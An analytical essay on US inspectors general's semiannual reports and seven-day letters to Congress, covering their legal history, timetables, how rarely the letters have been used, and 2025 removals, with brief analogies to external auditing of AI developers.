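# Seven-day letters and semiannual reports: how inspectors general report to Congress, and whether an AI developer's auditors could do the same

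## How the two reports reach Congress

An inspector general heads an independent audit and investigation office inside a US federal agency. The inspector general's staff audit the agency's programs, inspect its facilities and investigate suspected wrongdoing by its employees, contractors and grant recipients. The inspector general reports the findings to the agency head (a secretary, administrator, director or board) and to Congress. Congress created most of these offices through the *Inspector General Act of 1978*, now chapter 4 of title 5 of the US Code.

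The Act gives inspectors general two formal ways to report to Congress. Each inspector general writes a semiannual report on the office's work. An inspector general who learns of a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem must also report it to the agency head immediately, and the agency head must send that report, commonly called a seven-day letter, to Congress within seven calendar days. Both reports go through the head of the agency they criticize, who has a legal obligation, the forwarding duty, to pass them on.

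### Why Congress created the office

Federal agencies had auditors long before 1978. The Accounting and Auditing Act of 1950 required agency heads to maintain systems of internal control, including internal audit. Beginning in the late 1950s, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's own audit office, reviewed internal audit across 18 departments and agencies. The House Committee on Government Operations recounted in *The Inspector General Act of 1978* (1988) that in most cases the auditor reported to an official who also ran the activities under audit, so any bad findings went to the person they reflected on.

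The committee's investigations in the 1960s and 1970s found that some auditors could not open an audit without a superior's approval, some agencies had several audit units that barely communicated, and some audit cycles were as long as 20 years. At the Department of Agriculture, different units looked into the dealings of a businessman, Billie Sol Estes, over nearly ten years, but none took effective action until a newspaper exposed him.

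Agriculture responded in 1962 by setting up its own inspector general, who reported directly to the secretary. The office worked well by most accounts, but it existed only because the secretary wanted it. In 1974 a later secretary, Earl Butz, abolished it and split up its work. Around the same time the committee was investigating the Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW), where it found a central investigative unit of ten people with a ten-year backlog of cases. Congress gave HEW an inspector general by statute in 1976 and the new Department of Energy one in 1977. The 1978 Act extended the model to 12 more departments and agencies, and after that no secretary could close the office by memorandum.

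### Reporting to an agency head and to Congress

Under the Act, the agency head has "general supervision" over the inspector general and may delegate it only to the next officer in rank. But neither of them may stop the inspector general from starting, carrying out or finishing an audit or investigation, or from issuing a subpoena in the course of one. Some agency heads do have a limited power to intervene, chiefly on national security grounds.

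In February 1977, the Justice Department reviewed a draft bill that would have put inspectors general in six departments and five other agencies. Its review, *Inspector General Legislation* (1977), concluded that the bill violated the separation of powers because it gave executive branch officials "divided and possibly inconsistent obligations" to the executive and to Congress. The department recommended changes.

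The reporting lines in the 1978 Act differ from those in the two earlier statutes. The HEW and Energy inspectors general sent their reports directly to Congress, without needing anyone's clearance, though secretaries could comment on the semiannual reports. In an emergency, the inspectors general reported to the secretary immediately and to the congressional committees within seven days. Under the 1978 Act, they give both kinds of report to the agency head, who must forward them to Congress. The Justice Department's objection may explain the change, since an inspector general who reports through the agency head looks less like an executive official answering to Congress. Anyone who wants a company's internal auditors to warn a regulator, at an AI developer or elsewhere, must also choose between having the auditors report directly and having the company's head forward their reports.

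Congress still left inspectors general some ways to reach it directly. The original Act, *Public Law 95-452* (1978), requires each inspector general to keep the agency head and Congress "fully and currently informed" about fraud and other serious problems, through the required reports "and otherwise". That last phrase allows channels besides the semiannual report and the seven-day letter, so an inspector general may also telephone a committee's staff, brief its members in private or answer their questions. *Statutory Offices of Inspector General*, a Congressional Research Service review for the Act's twentieth anniversary, cites testimony at hearings as another such channel.

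Under another clause, nothing in the chapter permits anyone to withhold information from Congress, apart from a special rule on tax information. An agency head who objected to a briefing would therefore struggle to find support in the Act. But the protection is incomplete, because the express ban on interference covers audits, investigations and subpoenas and does not mention briefings.

A briefing also informs Congress, but it sets no deadline for the agency head and calls for no reply from the agency. A seven-day letter forces the agency head to act within a week. An agency head who disagrees with the letter must either put the disagreement in writing or leave the letter unanswered.

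### The semiannual timetable

The semiannual report covers the six months ending March 31 or September 30, and the inspector general must deliver it to the agency head by April 30 or October 31, respectively. The agency head then has 30 days from receipt to send it to the appropriate committees or subcommittees of Congress, along with a separate agency report containing any comments the agency head wants to make and statistics on what management has done about past audit findings. The current rules are in section 405 of the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* title.

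According to the Federal Maritime Commission's page *Semiannual OIG Reports*, the small agency's inspector general submits the report to the chairman by the April or October deadline. The chairman then sends it to Congress with management's report on the status of audit recommendations.

Within 60 days of sending the inspector general's report to Congress, the agency head must make copies available to the public on request, at a reasonable cost. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) puts the deadline at 60 days after the agency head receives the report, which would be up to a month earlier, but the wording of the Code supports the later date. The difference rarely matters now, because inspectors general routinely post these reports on their websites.

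### The seven-day provision, phrase by phrase

The urgent route takes up only two sentences. They used to be section 5(d) of the Act. Congress re-enacted the whole Act in December 2022, and the new version opens the section with a list of definitions, which pushed the provision down to section 405(e). (The Congressional Research Service still cites it as 405(d).)

Under the first sentence, an inspector general must report "immediately" to the agency head on becoming aware of "particularly serious or flagrant problems, abuses, or deficiencies" in the agency's programs and operations. The section defines seven terms, including "questioned cost" and "senior Government employee", but it does not define "particularly serious or flagrant" or give a dollar threshold or examples. Because the duty to report falls on the inspector general, so does the judgment about what qualifies. The provision gives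 an agency head no power to downgrade a problem and a committee no power to order a letter. A problem need only be particularly serious or flagrant, not both, so on a plain reading a small but brazen abuse or a grave but unintended failure could qualify.

The seven-day provision applies once an inspector general becomes "aware" of an abuse. The inspector general does not need to have finished an audit, and the provision sets no standard of proof. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Congress requires an inspector general to report to the Attorney General, the head of the Justice Department, on having "reasonable grounds to believe" that someone has broken federal criminal law. Without a similar standard in the seven-day provision, two careful inspectors general could read it differently. One might report a credible early finding, while another might wait months, believing that nobody is "aware"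 of an abuse until the evidence has confirmed it.

"Immediately" applies only to the inspector general's step, from learning of the problem to telling the agency head, and Congress set no number of days for it. The second sentence gives the agency head "7 calendar days" to transmit the report but doesn't specify when that period starts. For the semiannual report, by contrast, the 30 days run "after receipt".

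The sensible reading is that the seven days also begin when the agency head receives the report. Counting from the day the inspector general learned of the problem would put an agency head in breach because of the inspector general's delay. The 1976 HEW statute supports this reading, because it counted the seven days from the report to the secretary. So does a rule from December 2022, when Congress created a similar urgent report for serious problems inside an inspector general's own office. The chair of the Integrity Committee, which handles allegations against inspectors general, sends that report to the inspector general concerned, who must pass it to the President, Congress and the agency head within seven days of receiving it. Congress stated the starting point in that rule but left the older provision unchanged.

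The seven days are calendar days, so weekends and holidays count. The provision contains no extension for a complicated case, an absent secretary or a dispute about the facts.

The agency head must send Congress "any such report", meaning the inspector general's, together with a second report containing any comments the agency head "deems appropriate". The Congressional Research Service says the inspector general's report must be sent "unaltered". Section 405 doesn't use that word, but the reading is fair, because an agency head who cut a paragraph or softened a finding would no longer be sending the report that the inspector general wrote. Disagreement belongs in the comments, which can be as long and as critical as the agency head likes.

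No publication rule applies specifically to seven-day letters, and the 60-day rule covers only semiannual reports, so Congress can receive a letter that the public never sees. For both kinds of report, section 405 does not authorize anyone to publish classified information, material that another law protects or, in most cases, details of an open criminal investigation. Neither kind may include information that would identify a whistleblower, even when it goes only to Congress, unless that person consents.

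Section 405 also sets no fine or disciplinary process for an agency head who withholds a letter, and it does not authorize the inspector general to sue. More surprisingly, it has no rule allowing or requiring the inspector general to send the letter straight to Congress on the eighth day. Congress wrote a similar rule for withheld information in another of the December 2022 amendments, which the U.S. Code prints in a note to the next section. An inspector general who has reported an unreasonable refusal of information must notify the congressional committees if the information has still not arrived 30 days later.

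An inspector general in that position can still brief Congress directly under the "and otherwise" duty. Since 2016, inspectors general have also had to send any document that recommends corrective action to the congressional committees with jurisdiction as well as to the agency head. They must post it online within three days of giving the agency head the final version, except where another law forbids disclosure. On a plain reading, this rule applies to a seven-day letter that recommends a remedy, so the inspector general must send that letter to the committees whether or not the agency head forwards it. But an early warning may well contain no recommendation, because the inspector general does not yet know what went wrong. Congress receives such a letter only if the agency head forwards it or the inspector general decides to contact Congress directly.

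### One problem on both calendars

The semiannual report can reach Congress much later than the seven-day letter. Suppose an inspector general learns on October 1, 2024, that a senior official has been steering contracts to a relative. October 1 is the first day of a six-month reporting period, so this case involves the longest wait for the semiannual report.

| Step | Semiannual report | Seven-day letter |
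|---|---|---|
| Inspector general learns of the problem | October 1, 2024 | October 1, 2024 |
| Report goes to the agency head | By April 30, 2025 | Immediately; here, the same day |
| Agency head sends it to Congress | By May 30, 2025 | By October 8, 2024 |
| Public can obtain copies | By July 29, 2025 | No deadline |
| Longest wait for Congress | 241 days | 7 days |

If the inspector general had learned of the contracts on March 31, 2025, the last day of the period, the semiannual report could still have taken 60 days to reach Congress. A seven-day letter does not replace that report, which must describe the significant problems the office uncovered during the period. The contracts would therefore normally appear there too, months after Congress first heard of them.

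The seven-day column assumes the best case, that the inspector general wrote on the day of discovery. If the office had first spent ten weeks interviewing witnesses, Congress would have heard in mid-December, and it would have been hard to show that the inspector general had broken the rule. The strict deadline applies to forwarding a document that already exists, which is the step that needs the least time.

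### Which inspectors general the rules cover

As of July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, 70 inspectors general operate under federal statutes, not counting those of the Army, Navy and Air Force, whose offices have a separate history. The Inspector General Act governs 63 of the 70, and the semiannual reporting duty and the seven-day rule apply to all 63.

Thirty-three inspectors general serve at cabinet departments and larger agencies, where the President appoints them with the Senate's consent. The other 30 serve at smaller bodies such as boards, commissions and government-sponsored enterprises, where the agency head appoints them. The official who appoints an inspector general can generally also remove one, so at many smaller agencies the person who must forward a seven-day letter can also dismiss its author. But Congress must receive written notice with the "substantive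 rationale" 30 days before a removal, and where a board or commission runs the agency, two-thirds of its members must agree in writing.

Seven inspectors general have their own statutes. Five serve legislative branch agencies: the Architect of the Capitol, the Government Publishing Office, GAO, the Library of Congress and the Capitol Police. The other two oversee the Central Intelligence Agency and the intelligence community, where special rules also govern whistleblower complaints. All seven write semiannual reports, though the required contents vary. Five of the seven also have a seven-day rule. The statutes for the GAO and Capitol Police inspectors general do not mention seven-day letters, although the Congressional Research Service notes that they may send them in practice. In all, statutes require 68 of the 70 inspectors general to report particularly serious or flagrant problems immediately.

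## What the semiannual report tells Congress

Inspectors general write semiannual reports whether or not anything urgent has happened. The Justice Department's report is a good example because the department's inspector general covers the FBI, the federal prisons, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the US Marshals Service as well as the department's lawyers. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) covers October 1, 2025, to March 31, 2026.

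### Six months at the Justice Department

The first pages are mostly numbers. The office issued 42 reports containing 108 recommendations. Its auditors produced 37 of the reports and questioned $487,192 of spending. Its investigators received 7,571 allegations, opened 88 cases and closed 104. The office also counted 42 convictions or guilty pleas, 65 firings, resignations and other administrative actions, and about $3.9 million in fines, restitution and other recoveries.

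The report then briefly summarizes the office's main work. One summary describes a review of how the FBI searches data collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, particularly when agents search for Americans. The office found that the FBI had reduced searches that broke the rules but still needed strict controls. Another summary concerns the FBI's Security Division, whose investigators had asked employees questions so vague and broad that they risked intruding on constitutionally protected activity. Neither finding has a dollar value, but a member of Congress would probably want to know about both.

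An asterisk marks the cases included because the law requires reporting confirmed misconduct by senior employees. In one, a former trial attorney in the department's health care fraud unit had deleted text messages with a defense lawyer from his government phone. A court sentenced him in February 2026 to a year's probation and a $5,000 fine.

A short chapter on open recommendations starts on page 39, after the chapters on the FBI, the prisons and the department's other parts. The department gives its own account in a separate document, *The Attorney General's Semiannual Management Report to Congress* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026). When the six-month period began, the department had not finished acting on $88,909 of disallowed costs (spending that management agrees the government should not pay for) from two of the inspector general's reports. Management agreed to disallow another $710,805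 during the period, and both amounts are small for a cabinet department.

Much of the material was already public. The office released its Section 702 review on October 2, 2025, the second day of the reporting period, so a committee that follows the office's website could have read the review months before the summary arrived. The semiannual report is more useful for information that an inspector general would not otherwise publish, most of which Congress began requiring in 2016.

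### Twenty-two required items, then sixteen

The law required 12 items in each semiannual report in 1999. Later amendments raised the number to 16, and the Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016 raised it to 22. Since then, inspectors general have had to describe confirmed misconduct by senior employees (for civilians, roughly those in the top grade of the general pay scale or above), retaliation against whistleblowers, and any attempt by the agency to interfere with their independence. They must also describe closed audits, inspections and investigations of senior employees that their office never disclosed to the public.

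The act also made inspectors general report the potential savings from recommendations that agencies had not carried out.

Congress shortened the list on December 23, 2022, but four days later it re-enacted the whole Act with the wording as of October 2021. The main text of the U.S. Code therefore still shows 22 items, and the shorter list appears only in an editorial note. CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal law, reproduces the note in full. The Justice Department office follows the shorter list. Its asterisk refers to misconduct by senior employees as item 13, which is item 19 in the main text.

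The 2022 amendments replaced the first 12 items with six and renumbered the rest, leaving 16. The main differences are these:

| Subject | 22-item list | 16-item list |
|---|---|---|
| Open recommendations | Each significant one from earlier semiannual reports, plus a summary of every earlier audit or inspection with recommendations outstanding | Every earlier recommendation still open, with its potential savings |
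| Agency slow to decide on an audit | The reasons for the delay and a desired timetable | Whether management has decided on each report issued in the period |
| Inspector general disagrees with a significant management decision | Information about the disagreement | No specific requirement |
| Agency refuses information | A separate item | Part of the item on interference |
| Senior employees' misconduct | Confirmed cases | Confirmed cases, including senior officials at agencies with no employees in the legal category |

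The shorter list is better on recommendations, since an inspector general can no longer leave out those that seem insignificant. But Congress gave up a useful requirement when it dropped the item on disagreements. An inspector general who thinks management has wrongly rejected a finding may still say so, because the law sets only minimum contents, but no longer has to. Offices may also link to material on their websites instead of repeating it, which should make the reports shorter.

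The item on interference covers budget limits meant to weaken the office, resistance to its work, and restricted or seriously delayed access to information. The inspector general must include the agency's justification. Before 2016 the nearest equivalent was a narrower item on refused information. The Justice Department office entered "None" beside that item in an older *Reporting Requirements Index*. Such an entry could mean the agency cooperated fully, or the inspector general settled a dispute without formally reporting it.

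### The trouble with savings figures

Several of the required items concern money, and the terms are easy to confuse. An auditor may *question* a cost because it seems to break a rule, lacks supporting documents or looks unnecessary. Management may then agree to *disallow* it, and the agency may *recover* some of the money. The auditor may also recommend that the agency put funds "to better use", for example by canceling a purchase it doesn't need, but the government saves that money only if the agency follows the recommendation.

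In its 1988 review, the House Committee on Government Operations found that semiannual reports had contained inflated savings figures. These figures went into the reports of the President's Council on Integrity and Efficiency, which brought the inspectors general together and published their combined results. For the six months ending in September 1981, the council claimed $388 million in audit recoveries. GAO checked the two agencies that accounted for nearly three-quarters of that total.

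The Transportation Department's share was $190 million, made up of $51 million the department had agreed to try to collect and $139 million in spending it might avoid. Over the previous three fiscal years, the department had recovered $20.2 million. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, had a share of $92.2 million, all of it potential. It had recovered $1,000 of the costs disallowed in audits from fiscal years 1978 through 1980.

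The committee also found gaps in how inspectors general reported cases. A House subcommittee had examined several Education Department investigations that the department's inspector general had not fully reported. The inspector general at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had written that only 16 employees were disciplined during one period. The committee pointed out that this was hard to read as a serious complaint about leniency, because the report did not say how many employees the office had investigated but not cleared.

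Amendments that became law later that month added definitions and new reporting requirements. They made it easier to distinguish questioned costs from recovered money, but headline totals can still combine the two. HHS's inspector general announced $5.56 billion for the six months to March 2026, according to Revenue Cycle Advisor's *OIG issues Spring 2026 Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). That total adds money due from investigations, audits and evaluations to savings that may never happen. The same report lists 78 audit reports and 173 recommendations, counts that are harder to inflate than dollar totals.

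### What readers and writers thought in 1999

GAO surveyed inspectors general about the semiannual report in 1998 and published the results in *Inspectors General* (1999). Of the 56 who answered, 35 wanted to write it once a year instead of twice. Only one wanted to abolish it, and eight suggested replacing it with another document, such as an annual performance report. The financial tables were the least popular part, and more than half of respondents wanted to change them. Inspectors general were judging their own product, and GAO did not verify their answers, so the survey is better evidence of how burdensome the report is than of how useful it is.

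In August GAO published a second study, also called *Inspectors General* (1999), which reviewed 112 semiannual reports and asked congressional staff and agency managers for their views. Most of the congressional staff found the reports useful and used them to prepare for hearings and to follow what the agencies and their inspectors general were doing. They were generally satisfied with getting one every six months, but wanted more information on agencies' systemic problems and whether agencies had acted on recommendations.

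Agency managers were much less impressed. In a GAO study quoted in Saldarini's *IGs set oversight priorities* (1999), they said the reports "did not provide any new information or perspectives" and were too detailed to help management. They wanted the top ten issues and a plan for solving them. Many inspectors general also favored shorter reports, with an executive summary, a 20-page limit and only the five or ten most important issues.

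The managers' complaint about novelty shouldn't count for much. They run the programs under audit and have usually seen each finding already, whereas a committee's staff may have to keep track of several agencies. Their complaint about length is stronger, because readers can miss a serious finding in a report that lists everything an office did in six months.

A summary of past work may also include little about risks that the office has not yet examined. Of the 52 reports GAO reviewed from inspectors general appointed by the President, 38 discussed information technology, but far fewer discussed computer security or the year 2000 problem, the risk that older software would misread dates after 1999. An AI developer's auditors could similarly write a routine report that describes many completed audits but barely mentions a dangerous capability they have not yet examined.

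### Recommendations that stay open

Even a clear and complete report may change nothing. A Senate staff report counted 15,222 open recommendations from inspectors general in 2016. That is an average of more than 200 for each of roughly 70 offices, which is more than the HHS office issued in the six months to March 2026. By then, Congress had been receiving lists of important unfinished recommendations twice a year for decades.

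The total combines recommendations issued the month before with ones that agencies had ignored for years. Some fixes take a long time, and some recommendations are wrong or too expensive. A large number of open recommendations is therefore weak evidence that agencies are defiant, but it shows that reporting a problem to Congress is not enough to get it fixed.

A separate 1994 law gives an agency head six months to decide what to do about an inspector general's audit findings and requires the agency to finish acting within 12 months of the audit report. If the agency misses the second deadline, the inspector general must list the matter in every semiannual report until the agency has finished. The main consequence of ignoring an item is therefore being listed again in the next report. A committee that wants more has to hold a hearing, cut a budget or pass a law.

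Congress still does not require semiannual reports to include a total of open recommendations, which makes it harder to see whether the backlog is shrinking. The Congressional Research Service (2019) also found that the level of detail varied from office to office. A 2018 bill would have required each office to report the number and status of its open recommendations, and would have created a searchable database of them. The database now exists on Oversight.gov, the inspectors general's shared website, according to the Congressional Research Service. A committee can look up a particular recommendation there without waiting for the next semiannual report.

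### After the removals of January 2025

President Trump removed inspectors general across the government in January 2025. *Oversight diminished* (2026), an analysis by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies federal management, compared cabinet departments' semiannual reports from after the removals with those from 2020 to 2024. Reports for the six months ending in September 2025 took an average of 106 days to become public, twice the earlier average of 53. A 43-day government shutdown fell in the weeks when offices normally prepare and send these reports, and the Partnership thinks it probably contributed to the delay.

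An average of 106 days is slow but not necessarily unlawful, since the deadlines together allow about 120. A publication date doesn't show when the committees received their copies or whether the inspector general or the agency head caused the delay.

The Partnership found that release times returned to normal overall for the next period, which ended in March 2026. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress, March 2026* (2026) is dated April 27, three days before it was due to the secretary. But HHS took 101 days to publish its report, about twice its usual time. The worst delays were at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Its report for the period ending in September 2025 took nine months to reach the public, about five months longer than the law allows. The inspector general's office blamed the shutdowns, which hit DHS harder than other departments.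 Its next report was still unpublished in mid-August 2026.

Semiannual reports now describe less work. In the six months to March 2026, cabinet departments' inspectors general issued on average 15 percent fewer audit reports and 25 percent fewer investigative reports than in 2020 to 2024. The Education Department's office issued 66 percent fewer audit reports. By May 2026 the average office had 19 percent fewer staff than in December 2024, and the three offices with the largest staff cuts also had the largest falls in investigative reports. These counts treat major and minor audits equally, but a shift to bigger projects is unlikely to explain falls of this size.

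Completeness is harder to judge. In 1999 GAO found that 102 of the 112 reports it reviewed covered every required item. The Partnership measured dates and output, so its figures don't show whether offices have left out items since the removals. An office that had done fewer audits could cover all 16 items and still tell Congress much less than before.

The Partnership could measure the decline only because every office publishes the same kinds of figures on the same schedule, and this is the best argument for a routine report. The fixed dates also make the report awkward for an agency head to suppress, since outsiders can see when one is overdue, as they can with the missing DHS report. An urgent letter has no due date that outsiders know about, so if an agency head holds one back, Congress may never learn it existed.

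But a fixed schedule is of little use for a problem that is happening now. On March 2, 2026, the DHS inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, wrote to congressional committees that the department was refusing to give his office access to information. *Undoing Accountability*, a report by the advocacy group Public Citizen, lists databases to which the department had revoked or denied access, including ones on immigration enforcement and border crossings. Cuffari noted in his letter that a department official's assistant had asked his office to send Congress the official's own letter too if the office reported continuing access problems. Refusals of this kind belong in the semiannual report under the item on interference, but DHS had still not published the report covering March 2 more than five months later.

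## How often the seven-day letter has been used, and why so rarely

Cuffari sent his March 2026 letter straight to the congressional committees without invoking the seven-day provision, which hardly any inspector general has used. No survey of inspectors general has found more than ten seven-day letters, and one covering more than eight years found none.

### The counts

The President's Council on Integrity and Efficiency made the first count of seven-day letters in June 1986 and updated it in 1989. GAO later ran two surveys.

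| Period | Who asked whom | Letters found |
|---|---|---|
| October 1978 to June 1986 | The council surveyed inspectors general | 8, from 6 inspectors general |
| October 1978 to 1989 | The council updated its survey | 10, from 7 inspectors general |
| January 1990 to April 1998 | GAO asked 57 inspectors general, and 56 answered | None |
| May 1998 to September 2007 | No survey | Unknown |
| October 2007 to September 2010 | GAO surveyed 62 inspectors general | 1 |
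| Since October 2010 | No survey | At least 2 (incomplete) |

The 1989 total includes the first eight letters, so inspectors general sent only two more in the three years or so after June 1986.

These surveys do not cover more than half of the Act's 48 years. They may also miss part of 1989, because the update has no published month. Congress inquired again in 2012, as the next section describes. The inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent both letters in the last row, one about the Chemical Safety Board in 2013 and one about the EPA chief of staff in 2019. Nobody has to publish a seven-day letter, so a list of public cases almost certainly misses some.

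The survey answers have weaknesses too. The 1998 answers on this subject were anonymous, so GAO could not ask for details. About two-thirds of the presidentially appointed inspectors general then in office had held their posts for only three to five years, so for the early 1990s they had to rely on office files or longer-serving colleagues. The CIA inspector general's office did not answer, and the later survey left out ten inspectors general who worked under separate statutes.

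GAO described the one letter from its later survey without naming the agency. On May 6, 2009, a presidentially appointed inspector general gave the agency's acting head a report objecting to a settlement with a grant recipient. The acting head sent it to the chairmen of many committees on May 12, a day before the deadline. Members of Congress took an interest, and GAO says only that the President resolved the issues.

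### What the first eight letters were about

The House Committee on Government Operations sorted the first eight letters by subject. Three opposed pending legislation and two complained of serious shortages in the inspector general's own funding. Only three reported serious problems in an agency's programs, the use most readers of the provision would expect.

The letters about legislation stretch the wording, since a bill that has not passed is hardly a problem in the "administration" of a program. The Act separately asks inspectors general to comment on proposed laws in their semiannual reports, but a letter was faster, and Congress could vote on a bill months before the next report arrived.

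The funding complaints are easier to defend. An office without enough auditors cannot do its job, and the agency head who had to forward the complaint often influenced the office's budget. These complaints also suggest that a modern inspector general could use a seven-day letter to report obstruction by the agency.

### How rare the letters are

The 56 offices that answered the survey sent no seven-day letters in the 100 months from January 1990 to April 1998, or about 467 office-years. At two a year, they would have owed about 933 semiannual reports in that time. From October 2007 to September 2010, 62 offices sent one letter and about 372 semiannual reports over 186 office-years.

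Inspectors general used the letter more often in the early years. They sent eight from October 1978 to June 1986, when between 14 and 21 offices existed at various times. That period covers roughly 107 to 161 office-years, so they sent one letter for every 13 to 20 office-years. The 26 presidentially appointed inspectors general who answered in 1998 had sent none since January 1990. At the early rate, they would have sent 11 to 16. At the early rate for letters about agency programs alone, they would have sent four to six.

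The figure of 467 is a little too high, because some offices did not exist for the whole period. The Social Security Administration, for example, became an independent agency only in March 1995. An office-year is also a crude unit, since it gives a small commission with a few auditors the same weight as the Defense Department.

A bigger flaw in the comparison with semiannual reports is that those fall due even when nothing has gone wrong, while a seven-day letter is required only when there is a serious problem. The useful figure would be the share of such problems that led to a letter, but nobody has counted the problems. Without a definition of which ones qualify, two people counting them would probably get different totals.

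### Possible explanations

Inspectors general have treated the letter as a last resort. According to the 1986 survey, they reserved it for situations "so egregious as to require congressional oversight to produce a satisfactory resolution". That test is stricter than the law because it adds a condition, that the agency would not fix the problem unless Congress stepped in. An agency head could therefore avoid a letter by promising a remedy, however bad the problem was. This is the best-supported explanation for why letters are rare, because it comes from the people who decide whether to write them.

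The undefined threshold helps explain how inspectors general could adopt such a narrow test. But vague wording can also produce more letters, as the three about pending legislation show. The vagueness explains why inspectors general might disagree about what qualifies, but it doesn't explain why nearly all of them sent nothing.

Many problems also get settled without a letter. In 1988 an under secretary of defense wanted the department's inspector general, June Gibbs Brown, to get approval from senior officials before searching a contractor's premises. The secretary of defense wrote on the proposal that it was a good idea. Brown refused in a memorandum to him. The House Committee on Government Operations considered the proposal a serious threat to her independence and praised her prompt, firm reply, but she could fight it inside the department.

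GAO gave a similar explanation in 2011, saying that agencies and inspectors general usually resolved issues before a letter became necessary. It relied on the inspectors general's own accounts, and they had an obvious reason to say their problems had been solved.

Informal contact with Congress probably reduces the need for letters as well. The House committee found that inspectors general often spoke to members and their staff. Inspectors general also sometimes write to Congress together. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 47 of them signed a letter complaining that agencies were withholding documents. But the House committee found signs that some inspectors general had no contact with the relevant committees beyond their semiannual reports, so informal briefings cannot explain why those offices sent no letters.

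Another explanation is that the threat of a letter is enough. In the 1998 survey, 12 of the 22 presidentially appointed inspectors general who gave a view found the seven-day letter useful to a great or very great extent, as did 20 of the 24 appointed by agency heads. Ten others said they had no basis for judging. None of those who rated the letter had sent one during the period, so they were mostly rating its value as a threat.

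Three inspectors general told GAO that threatening to send a seven-day letter got immediate results. A fourth had twice threatened to send one, and the agency did what the inspector general asked both times. These accounts come from four anonymous people, and GAO did not report the agencies' side. We don't know how serious the problems were or whether the agencies would have complied without the threat.

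The threat is also hard to reconcile with the law, which requires an inspector general to report a particularly serious or flagrant problem. A problem bad enough to justify threatening a letter is probably bad enough to require one, even if the agency then agrees to fix it. The threat makes more sense in a dispute over documents, because handing them over may end the dispute before it becomes a serious problem.

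Damage to relations with the agency head is harder to measure. Inspectors general depend on management to carry out their recommendations, and a seven-day letter requires the agency head to forward to Congress a report of serious problems at their own agency. The House committee tried to reassure inspectors general that a letter need not reflect badly on management, which suggests that many people thought it did.

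Some early inspectors general were too close to management to make much use of any independent channel. At the EPA in the early 1980s, the administrator's office controlled the inspector general's correspondence with members of Congress. A later acting inspector general said the office "never had independence". An office in that position was unlikely to send Congress a letter attacking the administrator. But the EPA was an extreme case, and it doesn't explain why better-protected offices sent no letters in the 1990s.

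Inspectors general may also fear losing their jobs. Most have no fixed term, and the Congressional Research Service lists only the Postal Service's inspector general as removable solely "for cause", such as misconduct or neglect of duty. Congress considered giving the others similar protection in 2008 but dropped the proposal before passing that year's reforms, according to *The Watchdogs After Forty Years* (Tyler and Jones, 2018), a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight.

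Fear of removal does not fit the early figures well. The Reagan administration removed the sitting inspectors general in 1981, yet inspectors general sent eight letters in the period that included those removals. In 1998, 81 percent of presidentially appointed inspectors general and 73 percent of agency-appointed ones said they had enough independence to do their work, and no inspector general had sent a letter in more than eight years. Fear may have deterred some of the others, but it is unlikely to explain why none of the 56 sent a letter.

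The letter of May 2009 may be a more troubling example. That year President Obama removed Gerald Walpin, the inspector general of the Corporation for National and Community Service, which makes grants. The administration said it had lost confidence in his work, but Tyler and Jones say it did not give clear evidence of misconduct. GAO says the letter concerned a grant recipient, so Walpin could have written it. Neither GAO nor Tyler and Jones make that connection, and even if he did write the letter, it may not have been why he was removed.

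Tyler and Jones also point to how offices measure success, arguing that semiannual reporting encourages inspectors general to pursue small cases that add to their totals of savings and completed reports. A seven-day letter adds little to either total. The idea is plausible, and the review group behind the report included five former inspectors general, but nobody has tested whether offices with fewer such targets send more letters.

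### A deterrent or a dead letter

A low count cannot show which explanation is right. The number of letters depends on how many serious problems inspectors general find, how often they threaten a letter, how often the agency gives way, and whether they carry out the threat when it does not. Suppose inspectors general find 100 serious problems. These invented figures show three ways to end up with one letter:

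| | Threats work | Inspectors general stay silent | Threats are empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious problems found | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Letters threatened | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Problems fixed after a threat | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Letters sent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Problems with neither a fix after a threat nor a letter | 0 | 99 | 99 |

The provision is a great success if threatening to send a letter works, but close to useless if inspectors general stay silent or make empty threats. Congress would see the same single letter in either case.

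Inspectors general sent no seven-day letters from 1990 to 1998, which limits the case that the letter was a strong deterrent. If they had threatened 100 letters and agencies had given way 95 times, five letters should have followed. There may have been none because agencies gave way nearly every time, because inspectors general didn't follow through, or because they made few threats. The last explanation seems most likely, since only four inspectors general are known to have told GAO about any threats.

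A record of the threats and of what each agency did next would be better evidence. Investigators could also look for serious problems that came to light later and check whether the inspector general had known about them. A regulator that received no urgent letters from an AI developer's auditors would need similar records before treating the absence of letters as a good sign.

The House Committee on Government Operations wanted inspectors general to stop treating the letter as a last resort. In its 1988 review, it urged them to make a greater effort to report particularly serious or flagrant problems this way, whether or not the agency agreed to act. An inspector general could use the same letter to describe the problem and tell Congress what management was doing about it.

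The committee had the better reading of the law, because the provision makes no exception for an agency that promises to fix the problem. Congress may also need to know about a serious failure even when management is handling it well, for example because the fix requires money or other agencies have the same weakness. If letters were more common, sending one would also be less of an accusation.

Sending letters more often would have drawbacks. An inspector general who always sends one cannot offer to hold it back in return for cooperation, and committees might pay less attention if letters arrived every month. But GAO's two surveys found only one letter in roughly 653 office-years, so inspectors general could have sent many more before committees tired of them. They do not seem to have taken the committee's advice, since the long period without any letters began fifteen months after it was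 published.

### Warnings to Congress since January 2025

Fear of removal is a more convincing explanation for the letter's rare use now than in the 1990s. President Trump fired 17 inspectors general on January 24, 2025, and at least four more by March 2026, according to Public Citizen. The emails to the first group gave "changing priorities" as the reason. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, found that the January firings violated the Inspector General Act but did not order the government to reinstate the eight who had sued.

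Several removals came soon after a public warning or a letter to Congress. On February 10, 2025, the inspector general of the US Agency for International Development, Paul Martin, published a notice that staff cuts and a funding pause had weakened oversight of $8.2 billion in humanitarian aid. Trump fired him the next day. On May 23, the Education Department's acting inspector general, René Rocque, told House committees that the department was withholding documents from her office and denying it access to staff, and Trump removed her 12 days later.

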